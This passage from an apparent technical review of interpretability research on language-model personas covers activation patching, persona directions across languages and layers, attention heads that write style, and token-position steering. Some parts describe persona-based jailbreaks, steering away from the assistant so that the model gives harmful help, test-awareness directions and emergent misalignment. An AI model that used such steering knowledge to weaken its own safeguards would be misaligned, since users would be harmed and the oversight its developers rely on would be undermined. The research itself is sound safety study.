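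They also refitted the probe after training to see whether the truth direction had turned. They compare its cosine similarity to the original probe after ordinary persona fine-tuning (0.97) and after emergent misalignment (about 0.58), but the first figure comes from layer 30 and the second from layer 56. At layer 56, the similarity was 0.82 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.40 after Open Character Training. The direction turned furthest after Open Character Training, even though truth scores shifted less there than in the misaligned model, so a larger turn evidently does not mean a larger shift in scores.

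Role-play reversed the truth reading in one study and shifted it only slightly in the other. The position of the measurement probably isn't the main reason for this difference. Lampinen and colleagues read the character's own answer, while Sturgeon and colleagues read statements in the user's message. Position could matter, because emotion directions for the present speaker and the other speaker are nearly perpendicular. But Sturgeon and colleagues report much the same results when they place the statements in the assistant's turn.

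The subject of the conversations seems more important. The two that produced the reversal were about the very claims being tested. By the time Lampinen and colleagues asked about chakras, the character had been preaching about them for several turns. Darwin's prompt gave an identity, an era and a style, and the biographical facts did not state the errors being tested. Those errors were therefore closer to Lampinen and colleagues' general questions, which kept their order. If this is right, the studies don't conflict, because a character's explicit claims would move the reading a lot, while the rest of its presumed worldview would move it only a little. A good test would be to have Darwin defend the aether for ten turns, then ask about both the aether and errors that had not come up.

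"Depth" can also mean how hard a change is to undo. The reversal in Gemma was large, but a single exchange of self-criticism undid much of it. Open Character Training moved the truth scores much less, yet the model usually maintained the persona's errors when challenged. A larger change in a reading is therefore not always deeper in this sense.

### One Assistant Axis or several

These experiments show that readings of truth and preference depend on the persona, but none of them tests a persona direction, so they leave open whether the Assistant Axis keeps its own meaning. Extracting the axis again in each new context and comparing the results may not settle this, because refitting can itself create differences. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B various prompts telling it to deceive rivals. Under one of them, a refitted probe scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe carried over unchanged from another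 prompt scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both probes scored perfectly on allies.

Directions also depend heavily on the wording of the prompts used to build them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two built from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. For truth, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that asking the model whether a statement is correct can make the direction for factual statements almost perpendicular to the one fitted without an instruction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, found that adding a relevant passage rotated the truth direction in all four models they tested, and rotated it further when the passage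 contradicted what the model had learned.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tested the Assistant Axis directly by repeating Lu and colleagues' extraction in Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, with translated versions of 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish and averaged 0.74. It was generally higher for languages with more text on the web, but Chinese was an exception at 0.62, despite being one of the most common.

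Sampling noise explains little of this. Two separate extractions had a similarity of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili. Dividing 0.38 by √(0.97 × 0.89), the usual correction for noise in both measurements, raises it only to about 0.41. Translation could still contribute, since a language model translated all the prompts and nobody checked the translations by hand.

Steering along the different axes nevertheless has similar effects. Yoo and colleagues combined harmful requests in nine languages with a prompt telling the model to play an amoral character. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful help 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. This difference is statistically clear but small compared with the differences in angle, and strong steering towards the assistant reduced harmful help by similar amounts along either axis.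 Qwen's assistant directions therefore seem to be partly shared across languages, and the English axis works in other languages, though slightly less well than their own.

A fixed limit on the projection carries over less well to other languages. Yoo and colleagues projected the default assistant's activations in each language onto the English axis and compared them with the limits that Lu and colleagues had set for capping. The English default was above the limit, but the defaults in all 30 other languages were below it, generally by more in languages with less text on the web. Capping would therefore alter the model in those languages even when it was behaving as the default assistant. The study used separate replies in each language, not conversations that switch between them. But if the same offsets appear within a conversation, switching from English to Swahili could lower the projection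 in a way that looks like drift away from the assistant.

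## Which layers compute the persona

A persona direction can differ between layers as well as between contexts. Lu and colleagues mostly read the Assistant Axis at the middle layer but capped activations along it at later layers, and neither choice shows which layers compute the persona. If only a few layers do, information about the persona has to reach each new token early enough for those layers to use it, which limits how a persona could pass from one token to the next.

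### Reading, computing and steering

Researchers study which layers compute the persona, where they can read it, and where steering changes it. These questions are easy to confuse, but their answers can differ. Suppose only layer 2 of a four-layer model computes the persona, by fetching the word "ghost" from the system prompt and writing a ghost persona into the residual stream at the current token. A probe could read the persona after layers 2, 3 and 4, because it stays in the stream. Steering might work after layers 2 and 3 but not after layer 4, because no layer remains to turn the persona into suitable words.

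Danilov and colleagues found gaps of this kind in Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. In early tests, steering at layer 29 had little effect on the text. Steering certain features at layer 9 moved the activations between the default assistant and role-play, and this shift was largest around layer 20. The shift remained after the researchers subtracted the part due to the added vector's overlap with the direction they used to measure it, so the layers in between must have amplified it.

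A large change in a layer's activations doesn't show that the layer caused a change in behaviour. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tests for this by replacing activations with those from a run without the system prompt. It does this separately for the five layers that the prompt changes most and the five it changes least, then compares the effects on the output.

### Activation patching

Replacing activations from one run with those from another is called activation patching. Suppose a researcher gives a model the prompt "You are a ghost. Who are you?" and stores its activations. The model's next word is "ghost" with a probability of 80%. With "pirate" in place of "ghost" in the prompt, that probability is 2%. The researcher then reruns the pirate prompt, but replaces the vector at one token position, after one layer, with the stored vector from the ghost prompt. These are invented probabilities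 of "ghost" in a four-layer model:

| Vector replaced | At the role word | At the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 4 | 2% | 80% |
| After layer 3 | 5% | 76% |
| After layer 2 | 70% | 10% |
| After layer 1 | 79% | 2% |
| Token encoding | 80% | 2% |

The top and bottom rows would look like this in any standard transformer. Before the first layer, replacing the encoding of "pirate" with that of "ghost" turns one prompt into the other, and replacing the last token's encoding changes nothing because the last token is the same in both prompts. After the final layer, only the last token's vector determines the next word. The rows in between are the informative ones, and they show that attention moves the persona from the role word to the last token mostly in layer 3.

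Patching only the role word would suggest that the early layers matter, while patching only the last token would suggest that the late layers do. Researchers often patch the last token, partly because prompts of different lengths line up only there. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models respond to cues about the user's identity, gives this reason.

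*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts patching with probing, which finds only correlations, and describes patching as a basis for "definitive causal claims". Patching can support such claims about the effect of the replaced vector, but it doesn't show which layer computed the vector's contents, since a vector that has an effect when patched after layer 3 may contain something that layer 1 computed. To narrow down the source, researchers can patch only what one attention layer or one multi-layer perceptron adds to the residual stream.

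### From a role word to a character

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) applies activation patching to personas that differ in a single word, such as "good student" and "bad student". The main model was Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, and it answered multiple-choice exam questions. For each of ten pairs of personas, Poonia and Jain selected questions that the model answered correctly as one persona and incorrectly as the other. They then ran the model as the persona that failed, replaced one component's output with its output from the persona that succeeded, and measured how much the correct answer's score rose relative to the average of all four options.

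The perceptrons in layers 1 to 3 and the attention in layers 9 to 11 had the largest effects. The early perceptrons had no direct effect on the answer, so their influence must have passed through later layers. Some of the most important attention heads also attended especially to the persona word. When Poonia and Jain patched the early perceptrons with activations from a different kind of persona, these heads attended less to it. They conclude that the early perceptrons enrich the persona word's representation and that attention in the middle layers uses the result.

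The evidence for the middle layers is more informative than the evidence for the early ones. Patching the first perceptron at the persona word alone worked almost as well as patching it at every position, but the two prompts differ only in that word, so patching the other positions changes little. Early layers may well enrich any word in this way, whether or not it describes a persona. The effect on behaviour was also tiny. Students with negative descriptions gave the correct answer a probability only 0.0027 lower on average than students with positive ones, so the model was probably nearly undecided on the selected questions. Choosing the letter of an answer also involves much less of a character than speaking as that character does.

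An example closer to role-play appears in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal. When the model is told to be a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27, it says that this sounds like a problem for grown-ups and suggests playing with blocks. The researchers traced which features contributed to this reply. They found that the model went from "preschool student" to children of preschool age, though the prompt mentions neither a child nor an age, and then to role-playing a child.

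*Tracing the Persona Circuit* (ICML 2026) describes a similar sequence for fictional characters and requested personalities. The model first gathers clues about the character, then combines them into a stable "character intention", and finally expresses it in words. In long conversations, the character often drifted when the requested personality was present but too weak to overcome the model's usual assistant-like behaviour. Strengthening the character signal during generation made the character more consistent. A probe could therefore still detect a persona that had faded from the text, which is another reason to distinguish reading a persona from controlling it.

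Danilov and colleagues' results also suggest that the details of a character appear in later layers. They examined features at layers 9, 17 and 22, mostly at the tokens between the user's message and the reply. After filtering, they found 5, 48 and 36 features, respectively, that affected tone, such as "childlike" or "gritty", and 2, 24 and 42 that introduced a subject, such as dogs or teaching. Only layer 9 had features that made the assistant step in and comment on how it would play the role. They interpret this as the model first settling who will speak and then how that character talks. However, each layer has its own dictionary of features, which may explain some of the difference in counts.

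### Combining a persona with a task

A prompt such as "As Yoda, write a haiku about Monday mornings" specifies both a persona and a task. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, asked whether their effects on the residual stream simply add up. Xu compared four prompts: a baseline with "a thoughtful person" and a general request for advice, one that changed only the persona, one that changed only the task, and one that changed both. If h_B is the baseline activation, and h_X and h_Y are those with only the persona or only the task changed, the additive prediction for the combined prompt is

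h_B + (h_X − h_B) + (h_Y − h_B)

If h_B = (1, 1), h_X = (3, 1) and h_Y = (1, 4), the persona adds (2, 0) and the task adds (0, 3). Adding both to h_B gives a prediction of (3, 4).

Xu replaced the real activation at one token and layer with this prediction. The measure of damage was the KL divergence over the next ten tokens, which is zero if the model's probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart. These are the medians for Gemma 2 2B over 12 combinations of persona and task:

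| Layer (of 26) | Last prompt token | First generated token | Second generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.371 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.0004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Results were similar in two small Qwen models and in 48 combinations with longer persona descriptions. So replacing the activation with the sum near the start of an answer does little damage in early to middle layers.

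This could be because the sum is accurate, or because the replaced vector hardly matters. At layer 6, the last prompt token may contain little about the persona yet, and later layers can still fetch whatever they need from the rest of the prompt. One of Xu's own experiments suggests that they do. Xu chose words that each of eight personas should use, such as "single point of failure" for an engineer, and counted how many of 24 replies contained at least one. The replacements were at layer 14 of the last prompt token:

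| Condition | Replies with a persona word |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, no change | 16 of 24 |
| Activation replaced with the additive prediction | 14 of 24 |
| Persona's effect subtracted | 15 of 24 |
| No persona in the prompt | 1 of 24 |

The test shows that the model doesn't depend on the persona information at this one token and layer. As Xu argues, the model can get the persona for its reply by attending to earlier parts of the prompt. Xu also takes the 14 as confirmation that the additive prediction carries the persona's content, but the test can't show this, because subtracting that content did no worse.

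Inserting the persona at the same place also failed. Xu replaced the persona description with "a thoughtful person" and inserted the real activation from the full prompt at the last prompt token, at layer 14. The median KL divergence from the full prompt's continuation fell only about 13%, from 3.05 to 2.64. The additive prediction did worse, at 2.84, and inserting it at up to nine layers didn't help. A single vector probably can't hold everything in a description several sentences long, so this isn't a pure test of persona. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the model condenses a persona into the last prompt token and continues from there.

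### Attention heads that write the style

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that write persona vectors into the residual stream. They studied six traits, including evil, humorous and "loser" (a defeatist character), in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In every layer, they extracted persona vectors from the inputs and outputs of attention and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), to compare what the stream already contains with what each component adds.

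The persona vector's direction in the residual stream changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply after one attention layer (20 of 28 in Qwen, 14 of 32 in Llama), and then stayed almost constant. One large addition would produce this pattern. If the persona vector is (1, 0) and attention adds (0, 10), the result is (1, 10), almost at right angles to the original. A later layer that adds (2, 0) then turns it by only about 11 degrees. The researchers repeated the analysis with average activations from replies to 1,000 ordinary questions. Llama showed no sharp turn at the same layer, and Qwen showed a weaker version of the pattern, so the turn seems related to personas in particular.

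Izawa and colleagues then steered the output of each attention layer and each perceptron separately. Steering the attention layer at the turn strongly increased the trait, except that layer 19 worked better for hallucination in Qwen. Steering the perceptrons had little effect.

Within these layers, they scored each head by how much it contributes to the persona vector of the whole attention output:

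score of a head = ⟨head's part of the vector, whole vector⟩

Suppose three heads contribute (3, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 0). The whole vector is (4, 0), and the scores are 12, 8 and −4. They add up to 16, the squared length of the whole vector, so the scores divide that total among the heads, and a negative score means that a head works against the rest. In the real models, three heads stood out for nearly every trait: 3, 5 and 28 in layer 20 of Qwen, and 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads. (One of their lists for Llama includes both a head 0 and a head 32, which can't both be right in a layer with 32 heads, so anyone reusing the numbers should check them.)

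Steering only these heads also did less damage to the text. The researchers compared the average trait score each method could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or more out of 100. For humor in Qwen, steering the heads reached 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the perceptron. Steering the heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama.

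Good steering results don't prove that the heads compute the persona, so the researchers also set head outputs to zero while a system prompt asked for the trait. In Qwen, they removed the high-scoring heads of layer 20, then also those of layers 15 and 19. The trait score fell sharply, but not when they removed random heads. This is good evidence that the model uses the high-scoring heads to express a persona. However, the drop came from removing heads in three layers, which fits poorly with the abstract's claim that "only three heads" govern persona and style. Because the researchers zeroed the heads at every token of the prompt and the reply, the heads might matter while the model reads the instruction, while it writes, or both. Knowing which is central to determining whether the model recomputes the persona at each token.

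The sharp turn may not be typical of larger models. In Gemma 3 12B, the direction turned several times, at layers that depended on the trait, and steering worked at the even-numbered attention layers from 18 to 28, out of 48. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its perceptrons for each token, the direction didn't turn sharply. Steering worked at layers 27, 32 and 39 of 48, and the best layer varied by trait. Izawa and colleagues suggest that larger models may compute the persona over more layers, or that the architecture explains the difference. Both models differ from the smaller ones in size and architecture, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

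### Capping several layers at once

Lu and colleagues found that capping the Assistant Axis was useful only when they did it at several layers at once. They tried bands of 4, 8 and 16 adjacent layers in Qwen 3 32B, and of 8, 16 and 24 in Llama 3.3 70B. The best bands were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. With these settings, capping at every token reduced harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks.

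Attention could explain why capping a single layer wasn't enough. Suppose capping sets a minimum projection of 5 in each of eight layers, and attention in each layer brings in enough of the ghost persona from earlier tokens to lower the projection by 1. Capping only after the first layer raises the projection to 5, but the other seven layers then lower it to −2. Capping after all eight keeps it at 5. The perceptrons could also lower the projection, and the experiment doesn't distinguish their effect from attention's. Later layers don't undo every change, since Lu and colleagues could shift the persona by steering at a single middle layer, though steering can push further than capping.

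Lu and colleagues chose the best bands for their trade-off between reducing harmful responses and preserving abilities, so these bands are not necessarily where the persona is easiest to control. Intervening on a band in the middle of the model might control the persona just as well but disrupt other computations more.

### Comparing the depths

The table gives depth as the layer number divided by the number of layers in the model. Some studies count layers from 0 and others from 1, which can shift a figure by up to 6 percentage points in the smallest model.

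| Question | Study and finding | Model | Layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Danilov and colleagues: tone features become common | Gemma 3 4B | 17 of 34 | 50% |
| Read | Danilov and colleagues: most subject features | Gemma 3 4B | 22 of 34 | 65% |
| Read | Murugan: most persona-specific features | Gemma 2 2B | 21–24 of 26 | 81–92% |
| Compute | Poonia and Jain: perceptrons | Llama 3.2 1B | 1–3 of 16 | 6–19% |
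| Compute | Poonia and Jain: attention | Llama 3.2 1B | 9–11 of 16 | 56–69% |
| Compute | Xu: sum of effects works (KL below 0.1) at the last prompt token | Gemma 2 2B | 6–10 of 26 | 23–38% |
| Compute | Zhao and colleagues: largest patching effects | Qwen3 4B | 11–19 of 36 | 31–53% |
| Compute | Izawa and colleagues: sharp turn at an attention layer | Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Compute | Izawa and colleagues: sharp turn at an attention layer | Llama 3.1 8B | 14 of 32 | 44% |
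| Steer | Izawa and colleagues: hallucination | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% |
| Steer | Izawa and colleagues: attention outputs | Gemma 3 12B | 18–28 of 48 | 38–58% |
| Steer | Izawa and colleagues: attention outputs | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27, 32, 39 of 48 | 56%, 67%, 81% |
| Steer | Lu and colleagues: best capping band | Qwen 3 32B | 46–53 of 64 | 72–83% |
| Steer | Lu and colleagues: best capping band | Llama 3.3 70B | 56–71 of 80 | 70–89% |

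The clearest disagreement comes from Izawa and colleagues, who used the same method and traits in two models of similar size and found the sharp turn at 71% of the depth in one and 44% in the other. Some of the spread in the table is therefore real variation between models, so a layer that works in one model is a poor guide to the best layer in another.

Murugan's *Persona Subgraphs* compared eight personas in Gemma 2 2B and found that the features specific to each were concentrated in layers close to the output. Danilov and colleagues report that *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (2025) also found that personas diverge most in later layers. Neither result shows that late layers compute the persona. Late layers help select the next word, and a pirate and a lawyer use different words, so these layers should differ between personas wherever the persona is computed. Each layer also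 adds to the residual stream, so differences that begin early can keep growing in later layers.

The token position matters too, as in the ghost and pirate example. In Poonia and Jain's work, early layers act on the persona word itself, while Xu's results come from the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. Most of the evidence on computation still fits one sequence. Early layers interpret the words that describe the persona. Then, usually in the middle layers, attention moves this information to the token where the model is writing, and later layers turn it into wording.

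### What attention brings to each new token

If this sequence is right, the model has to retrieve most of its information about the persona again at each new token. Xu's subtraction experiment supports this, because the persona persisted after it was subtracted at one token. So does the finding that steering attention outputs worked much better than steering perceptron outputs, since only attention can bring in information from other tokens.

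In Qwen 2.5 7B, attention in layer 20 reads earlier tokens' activations from after layer 19, so it can't copy the new persona direction that layer 20 wrote at those tokens. Because of the sharp turn, the persona vector points elsewhere in those activations, and the heads must build the new direction again at every token. Layers 21 to 28 could copy the new direction, but it hardly changes there, and steering those layers' attention outputs had little effect.

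This counts against the simplest form of retrieval, in which each token copies a finished persona from the one before. It doesn't show whether the model retrieves or re-derives the persona, because the less processed information could be anything from the word "ghost" to a nearly complete persona from earlier layers. It also doesn't show that the projection is steady. How much a head writes depends on the current token's query, so the three heads might write a lot at some tokens and almost nothing at others. Izawa and colleagues averaged over reply tokens, which would hide this variation. Recording the heads' output at each token of a reply, along with the earlier tokens they attend to, would show how steady the signal is and where it comes from.

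In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about where the persona comes from, although they studied habits trained into a model rather than personas it was asked to play. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3 4B to mention goblins, each under a different system prompt. Some copies then mentioned goblins only under that prompt, while others did so under many prompts. The researchers replaced a copy's activations at one layer with the original model's, either at the tokens of the system prompt and the user header, or at the header that introduces the assistant's reply. They did this only during prefill, so any effect on later tokens had to start from the replaced activations.

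In copies that mentioned goblins only under the system prompt they were trained with, replacing the activations at that prompt removed much of the habit, while replacing those at the assistant header did little. The copy trained under "You are a helpful assistant", which mentioned goblins widely, showed the opposite pattern. Copies trained to cheat on coding tests followed a similar trend, though the assistant header mattered more for most of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the system prompt's tokens may carry the influence of a particular persona, while the assistant header carries that of the default one. If they are right, a model could set up its default persona again at the header before every reply, while a persona defined in the system prompt would depend on tokens that are further back with each turn.

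## Steering at chosen token positions

Zhao and colleagues replaced activations at particular tokens to find out which positions a trained habit depended on. Steering at particular tokens instead tests whether changing the activations at a few positions is enough to change the rest of a reply. Some of these experiments can also show whether the effect carries forward through stored activations or through words.

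### Four ways to choose positions

If a prompt has 20 tokens and the reply has 30, a researcher can steer all 20 prompt tokens, only the last prompt token, the 30 generated tokens, or all 50. The model predicts the first token of its reply at the last prompt token, so steering there can change that prediction directly, but steering only the generated tokens can't. *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* notes that steering only the prompt happens entirely during prefill, so the computation it adds doesn't grow with the length of the reply.

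The effects of steering compound when it is applied at many positions. Suppose steering a token adds 3 to what it contributes through one attention head, before attention weighting. If a later token gives 10% of its attention to the last prompt token, steering only the last prompt token raises the head's output at the later token by about 0.3. Steering every token raises it by 3 however the head divides its attention, because the attention weights sum to one. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) use the same fact in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* to explain how a vector they added at every token could bypass attention patterns. The later token is also steered directly, so tokens that attend to it in the next layer are affected by both changes. If steering changes a generated word, that word also becomes part of the context for later tokens.

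Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, measured how much steering each option could take before the text fell apart. They steered Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B towards concepts such as C++ syntax, with replies of at most 32 tokens. For each option, they looked for the smallest multiple of the steering vector at which a majority of cases began to produce corrupted text:

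| Steered positions | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| Every token | 3 | 3 |

Both models tolerated steering at least ten times as strong at the last prompt token as at all prompt tokens. Steering the prompt and the reply together did more damage than the separate limits suggest. If damage added up in proportion to strength, Gemma's limit for steering every token would be 1 / (1/5 + 1/50), or about 4.5, and Llama's would be about 4.7. The measured limits are rough, round figures, so the gap between 4.5 and Gemma's measured limit of 3 may not be meaningful.

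The number of steered tokens can't be the whole explanation, because steering up to 32 generated tokens had the same limit as steering one prompt token. Steering the whole prompt may also distort the question, which steering generated tokens leaves intact. Longer replies might have lower limits too, since each corrupted word makes the next one harder to get right. None of the concepts was a persona, so the limits for persona directions could be quite different.

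### When one altered token can replace an instruction

Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering adds an existing steering direction at the last prompt token, and sometimes at the first few generated tokens, then stops. A theorem about attention led them to this method.

Let q be the query of the token that is reading, and write aⱼ for exp(q·kⱼ/√d), the unscaled attention weight on token j. The output of one head is then

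o = Σ aⱼvⱼ / Σ aⱼ

Let n be the last prompt token, and suppose someone adds one more token p after it as an instruction. According to the theorem, there is a vector r that can replace p. If h is the reading token's vector, then adding r to n's vector hₙ and leaving p out gives

o_steer(h) = o_prompt(h)

The proof makes token n stand in for both tokens. Steering has to give n their combined weight and their weighted average value:

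a′ₙ = aₙ + aₚ

v′ₙ = (aₙvₙ + aₚvₚ) / (aₙ + aₚ)

For example, suppose n has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, p has a weight of 3 and a value of 6, and the other tokens together have a weight of 4 and an average value of 1. With the instruction, the output is (4 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 8 = 3. Without it, steering must raise n's weight to 4 and its value to 5, and the output is (4 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 8 = 3.

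The vector that does this is

r = aₚ/(aₙ + aₚ) · (hₚ − hₙ) + c·z

The first part moves n's vector towards p's, which produces the right value. The second part uses a direction z that changes n's key but not its value, and a number c chosen to produce the right weight. The theorem requires that such a z exists and that it changes how much attention the query q gives to n. This requirement is probably easy to meet, because a head turns a vector with thousands of entries into a value with around a hundred, so many directions don't affect the value.

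The theorem holds the query and all tokens' original vectors fixed, although in a running model, changes in lower layers would alter both. It also leaves out positional encoding and the rescaling that models apply before attention. A real layer has many heads that all take the same steered vector as input, and Zhu and Zhu give an example in which two heads each have a suitable r but no single r suits both.

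A reply also contains many tokens with different queries, and r depends on the query. With one instruction token and one steered token, the match stays exact as long as the query doesn't change along two particular directions, out of perhaps 128. With four of each, there can be up to eight such directions. If the query moves along them, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance. Zhu and Zhu tested this on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's real attention, including the parts the theorem omits. The error grew with distance and tended to grow with the number of tokens.

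A single altered position could therefore influence later tokens much as an instruction does, through its stored key and value. Ordinary steering may not work this way, because its vectors come from averages over many examples, not from the formula for r. Zhu and Zhu compared the two kinds of vector for the safety direction in OLMo 3 7B and found positive cosine similarities. They call the directions "highly correlated" in the main text but describe only "partial directional alignment" in an appendix, which seems the safer description.

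### How well Prefix Steering works

Zhu and Zhu tested Prefix Steering on Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and on OLMo 3 7B and 32B. The five tasks were refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, and ending a maths solution with the answer in one of two formats. None of these tasks involves a persona. Politeness comes closest because it has to last for the whole reply, but a model can be polite without having any particular character.

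They compared steering one token, five tokens and the whole reply, with prompting and no steering as baselines. A judge model decided whether each reply showed the target behaviour. They measured damage to general ability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, or on the maths problems themselves. They tried strengths of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of an activation, at nine depths. At the highest strength, the push would largely outweigh whatever the token contained, so steering is closer to overwriting the token than adjusting it. They used 50 tuning examples to pick the combination of strength and depth that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered accuracy. They also tested a second method, which turns the activation to a chosen angle from the steering direction without changing its length.

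Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control gained by steering the whole reply, and usually reduced accuracy less. In some cases, steering the whole reply gave the strongest control. In a comparison of more steering durations on harmful requests in OLMo 3 7B, steering beyond a short prefix added only modest control and reduced accuracy further. Across the five tasks, steering five tokens in the same model gave stronger control than steering one, but also reduced accuracy somewhat.

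A stronger push could partly make up for a shorter one. When they steered the whole reply, by contrast, raising the strength produced few additional refusals and a substantial loss of accuracy. Zhu and Zhu also derive how strong a push at one token must be to match weaker pushes at many. If they steer a set of tokens S at strength λ, the matching strength at a single token j is

β = λ × (attention weight on S) / (attention weight on j)

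To match the effect of steering every token at strength λ, steering a single token would take λ divided by that token's share of the attention. If 128 tokens receive equal attention and each is steered at 0.1, the single token would need a strength of 12.8. If one of two tokens receives a quarter of the attention, steering it alone would take 4λ. Gemma's limits of 50 for the last prompt token and 5 for the whole prompt would be equivalent under this rule if the last token received a tenth of the attention that went to the prompt.

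The rule is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength still matched the attention output of full steering most closely, on average, of all the strengths tested. It isn't necessarily the best strength for behaviour, because matching full steering may also reproduce its damage.

Fading the steering out was not clearly better than stopping it after a short prefix. On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared steering only a short prefix with several schedules, including one that still steered at 37% of its initial strength after 128 tokens, and with two methods that adjust the strength at each token. Some of these gave more control, but none consistently improved both control and accuracy.

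The formatting tasks are the most relevant to persistence because the target behaviour comes at the end of the response. The model had up to 4,096 tokens to solve a problem, and its last line had to be "The answer is" followed by the answer, either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. Zhu and Zhu computed the direction at the last prompt token, as the average activation with a format instruction minus the average without one. They left the instruction out and added the direction over one or five positions. The steering affected the format of the last line, even though the reasoning came in between.

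One opening word can't easily explain this, since a solution that starts with "To solve this" could end in either format. But the steered model may have written its reasoning differently, for instance with more mathematical markup, and that text could have influenced the last line. Zhu and Zhu don't establish whether a lasting internal state or the generated text carries the effect. Rebuilding the cache without steering, just before the model writes the last line, would help separate the two.

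It is also unclear whether one token would be enough for a persona. Xu inserted the activation from a full persona prompt at the last prompt token of Gemma 2 2B and recovered only a small part of the prompt's effect. A request to put an answer in a box contains much less information than a description of a character.

### Evidence for each route

Sofroniew and colleagues ran an experiment in which only stored activations could carry the effect of steering. They wrote 64 activities, from explaining scientific concepts to helping someone defraud the elderly, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two, labeled (A) and (B), it would prefer. They supplied the opening bracket of the answer and compared the model's scores for A and B as the next token. From all 4,032 ordered pairs, they computed an Elo score for each activity, a rating also used to rank chess players.

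Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the middle layers only at the tokens that described half of the activities, and repeated the comparisons. The "blissful" direction raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, while the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity 212 points ahead of another wins about 77% of the time, and one 303 points behind wins about 15%.

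The words were the same with and without steering, and the model wrote nothing between the steered tokens and its choice, so the effect must have reached the choice through the keys and values of the steered tokens. The researchers could read preferences from the two directions about equally well across layers, but steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. They suggest that attention heads in those layers may attend to the preferred option based on how positive the active emotions are.

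It is less clear what the later token retrieved. In a separate test, the researchers steered the same kind of tokens and asked the model to describe the activity. At a strength of 0.3, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, the strength used in the preference experiment, it talked about brightening someone's day and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in preference may therefore have come from the model losing information about the activity rather than judging it more favorably. In either case, stored activations carried the effect, but only over a short distance, and they concerned an option rather than the speaker.

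Much of a steering effect can also reach later tokens through the generated text alone. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train vectors that improve mathematical reasoning, each added at every token in a single layer. One of the vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B acted on the last layer, whose output is never stored in the key-value cache, so it could affect later tokens only by changing which tokens the model generated. It still closed more than half of the performance gap between the base model and the fully trained one.

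Sinii and colleagues applied a steering vector at every token, but most of its benefit came from making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When they removed the vector and instead added "To" to the end of each prompt, average accuracy on six sets of maths problems rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector had a weaker effect and the favoured word was "Step". When the model always picked the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. The researchers think this is because a constant vector also disturbs later steps.

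| Experiment | Text between steering and result | Possible carriers |
|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues: activity tokens | fixed | stored activations |
| Sinii and colleagues: last layer | written by the model | words |
| Zhu and Zhu: short prefix | written by the model | both |

Prefix Steering could use the same control as the maths experiment. In one of Zhu and Zhu's examples, steering the last prompt token makes the model begin with "Sorry" and then refuse a request for drug synthesis instructions. Researchers could start unsteered replies with the steered model's first word. If the model refused almost as often, the altered activation would be adding little beyond that word. An opening "Arrr" might well be enough to produce a pirate persona, so a character that doesn't show in the first few words would be a better test of stored activations.

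### Constant steering and prompting

Persona studies often steer every generated token by the same amount, but a persona prompt affects some tokens much more than others. In Heyman and Vandeputte's sycophancy examples, the prompt changed activations most at sentence markers and at "branching points", where the reply could become more or less sycophantic.

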